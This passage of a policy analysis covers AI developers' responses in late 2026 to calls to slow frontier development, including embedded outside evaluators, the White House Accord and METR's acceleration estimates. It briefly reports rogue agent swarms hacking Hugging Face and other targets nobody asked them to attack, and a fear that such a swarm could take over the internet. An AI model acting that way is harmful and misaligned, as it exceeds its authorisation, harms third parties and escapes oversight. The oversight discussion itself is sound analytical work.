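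Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which the chief executives' statements of September 12 then increased. The post very likely caused the first part of that surge, but several events that followed it already had other causes. OpenAI's chief scientist had called for slowing down before Coxon posted. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development (Fortune, 2026), but he had already been campaigning on the issue. Anthropic published a fuller account of its own models' hacking incidents on September 9, but it had found the newest case in August while preparing material for METR.

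Coxon would have had little protection under California's whistleblower law if Anthropic had tried to punish him. He trained models until his last week, so he may not have counted as a covered employee, and he posted publicly about a danger he thought was still in the future. The non-disparagement terms in a company's policy matter more for someone like him than whistleblower statutes do.

### Shared expectations and private stakes

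A shared workforce can create expectations that no single employer controls. The best example is still the non-disparagement clause, which became hard to defend at Anthropic because of what had happened at OpenAI. People who have worked at two developers can also compare them in a way outsiders cannot, and neither company can easily prevent this. Coxon's judgment that Anthropic was the more responsible of the two is more informative than either company's description of itself, though it is one man's view after four months.

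The signatories of the July letter asked governments to act and demanded little of their employers, as sceptics say of the big letters in general. There is a legal reason for this. American courts generally protect joint appeals to the government from antitrust law, even when competitors make them, while an agreement between the same companies to slow down could be illegal. A joint appeal therefore carries the least legal risk of anything staff and executives at rival companies can do together. The signatories of the February letter did make a demand of their two employers, but both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway.

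The sceptics' point about money is stronger. Staff who stay own shares that lose value if their employer falls behind, and they may sincerely come to believe that staying is the responsible choice. At Anthropic, employees and founders together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so staff could use their formal power to weaken safety oversight as easily as to strengthen it.

The threat of employees leaving may have helped bring about OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, as Andrew Freedman of Fathom suggested. But he was an outsider giving an opinion, and OpenAI had another reason to pause, because it had an attack to investigate.

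Employees did not use any of these letters to ask a developer to keep a promise in its own safety framework. The week Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, staff at other companies signed a joint letter, but it was about the Pentagon. Employees have defended their right to speak and opposed particular customers, but they have not yet tried, publicly and across companies, to enforce the commitments in the frameworks.

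## What rivals did after calling for a slower pace in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, the heads of four competing developers publicly said that AI development should slow down. Anthropic also made a promise that would hold whatever the others did. The next three months are therefore a test, though a short one, of whether competitors match a company that restrains itself.

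### Who promised what on September 12

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

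Amodei does not want developers to stop training models. By pacing, he means that they should take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and that outsiders should confirm it. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to its systems, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in their way.
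3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately. The slowdown itself belongs to the later steps, which need other companies or governments to take part.

The other three leaders answered within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which surprised people because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

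Altman went further than Musk and Hassabis. He promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Staying private could have been expensive, although OpenAI still raised $11 billion privately in November. Berkowitz reports nothing as specific from Musk or Hassabis. Meta was not among the four companies.

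Both Anthropic and OpenAI had already stopped some training that summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that it did not need to pause, but revealed at the start of September that it had halted training of unreleased models for several weeks. Each company had attacks by its own models to investigate, so neither paused in response to the other's restraint.

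### How much access the evaluators got

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators on October 15. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that staff may talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment. The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

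Reuters had reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a lot of say over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open late in the talks.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The public terms for Apollo and Transluce are detailed enough to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

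| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's promise | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and records | About what Anthropic's risk teams can see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected safety tests |
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Pre-approved staff; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first | Pre-approved researchers |
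| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff tell it | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

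METR will also work at OpenAI, where it will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

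OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman said. The evaluator Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to each other. "Imagine being an 'employee'" without Slack, she said, who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

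Tomek Korbak called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him, so he is not a neutral source. But he knows better than most people what outside evaluators get to see, because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of them when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important restriction. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, embedded evaluators help because they let competitors learn about progress before a release. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model but cannot tell the public or OpenAI's competitors what it finds. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report and could act on it, which protects against careless management but does not reassure competitors.

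GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends that assessments be continuous, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that they have clear ways to escalate a problem. OpenAI does fairly well on escalation, since Transluce can take a dispute to the board committee if its contact at OpenAI does not settle it. Apollo's two reports in four months would also be frequent enough. But a pilot of six weeks or four months is not continuous, though it is far longer than the six days on site that OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

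Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses too. Anthropic gives only METR the highest of its three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, cannot publish anything without Anthropic's approval. Both developers also choose their own evaluators.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

OpenAI presented its evaluators as part of its commitments under a government agreement. Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge of September 12.

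That agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from September 29. The name uses Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered the government to adopt that day. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, six executives signed the one-page document with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

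Each company committed to four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and afterwards, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
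- an independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility of its steps becoming law. Its terms are much weaker than those Amodei asked for, because an auditor can meet them without working inside the company or publishing anything. OpenAI's November terms plausibly satisfy the accord. Its four layers also do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. At the signing, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. In the models of AI races, companies are least careful when they believe this.

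The accord brings in companies that had promised little or nothing specific on September 12. Google, Meta and xAI have now publicly accepted outside auditors. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set an auditor or a method, so each company can choose different ones. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, and Zuckerberg called the document a starting point for industry-wide standards.

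Those meetings carry less antitrust risk than talks about a joint slowdown, and they could matter more than the accord's four layers. In the two-company game described earlier, a promise to copy a careful competitor works only if the company making it judges that competitor correctly more than two-thirds of the time. If Google's auditor and OpenAI's auditor test different things, neither company will learn much about the other from a clean report.

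Another voluntary agreement followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The American and Chinese governments did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either, so neither agreement covers all the leading American developers.

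### Whether development slowed down

Companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI, however, halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

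By Amar Ujala's count, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models in the six weeks to November 18, or about two a week. They released the other 32 of that year's models at a rate of less than one a week. But the companies had probably done much of the work on the 12 recent models before September 12, so the faster releases are a poor measure of whether anyone slowed their research afterwards.

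METR's November report on Anthropic is better evidence because it also covers models the company had not released. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They estimated that the benchmark scores of its models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

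The estimate is fragile. It covers tasks with clear goals and easily checked answers, which may exaggerate real progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. However, METR had no obvious wish to find a speed-up, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that its team had not expected a substantial one.

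This finding is weak evidence of hypocrisy on Amodei's part, because METR measured a whole year and only the last few weeks of it came after his essay. He had also given the acceleration as his main reason for wanting to slow down. METR found no sign that the acceleration was ending. Anthropic finished training another internal model in September or October, and METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident about this.

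METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report let it learn more than public readers could. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up below a factor of two, but that Anthropic wrote in the private version that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted in a post that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them. The post is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

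Nothing comparable exists for Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI moved a little in this direction in late November, when it released figures on the perplexity of its models over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. If every developer reported this figure for the same text, outsiders could compare how fast they were improving without learning their methods. But perplexity is a poor guide to whether a model can hack a bank or deceive its makers, and a company could leave its best internal model out of the figures.

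### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

Anthropic took the most direct step towards a slower pace by postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 and said the company would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not good enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had already told investors on October 26 that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft.

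Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller beside METR's estimate. If Anthropic were advancing at twice its old pace and made no progress for six weeks, it would still average about 1.8 times the old pace over a full year (2 × 46/52). It would have to make no progress for 26 weeks to bring the average back to the old pace. This calculation overstates the effect of the delay, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

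In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. But he thinks democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China, which he puts at 6 to 12 months at most. By his figures, democratic countries acting without China could gain at most a year, and only by giving up their entire lead.

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, but only if the model advances the frontier, and safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. According to METR's report, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly one every month or two. A two-week wait takes up only part of that interval, but with a wait of 60 to 90 days, Anthropic would often finish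 a newer model before it could use the older one to help build successors.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research. This is a good argument for having evaluators inside the company. METR's staff there should be able to see whether training has started and what the new models are doing, though Anthropic might want to redact some of this information.

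Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but the index company MSCI was also adding the stock to its global indexes at the close, which forces many funds to buy. The rise suggests that investors did not expect six weeks to cost the company much, but it doesn't show that they reward caution.

### Two readings, and what would separate them in 2027

People who think competitors have begun to match each other can cite OpenAI's response on outside evaluation. Altman copied Amodei's promise within hours, and two months later OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine unreleased models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that nobody forced it to. On this reading, a gap between Altman's words and OpenAI's terms is to be expected in a first attempt, and the law has to require the rest. Amodei proposed five principles for such a law in November. One would bar companies from training or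 deploying models past certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match. This is close to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, except that it would bind every developer.

A sceptic would answer that the companies made promises that required little of them. Evaluators do not slow down training, and nobody can enforce the accord. OpenAI narrowed its promise as soon as lawyers had to write it down. It also had reasons to let evaluators in that were unrelated to Anthropic's example. California sued OpenAI in the same week over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

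The sceptic's case is stronger on speed and the optimist's on openness. Anthropic's delay has hardly tested its competitors yet, because by early December they had had less than a week to respond to Amodei's announcement.

Some evidence should arrive early in 2027. Transluce's pilot ends in January, and OpenAI has agreed that it intends to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the second round gives evaluators wider access to staff and lets them report on internal-only models, the November terms will look like a first step. If OpenAI repeats the pilot on similar terms, Korbak was probably right. Google, Meta and xAI could show that they take the accord seriously by naming their auditors and publishing the terms.

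The pace of development is harder to judge, because progress could slow for technical reasons rather than restraint. Repeating METR's measurement at several companies would help, especially if evaluators could identify which delays the companies had chosen. The most informative case would be one where waiting put a company at a competitive disadvantage, because a company that only wanted credit for caution would have little reason to keep waiting. For example, an evaluator might find a serious problem in a finished model just as a competitor releases a better one, or Anthropic might reach January with its security work incomplete while OpenAI and Google continue training.
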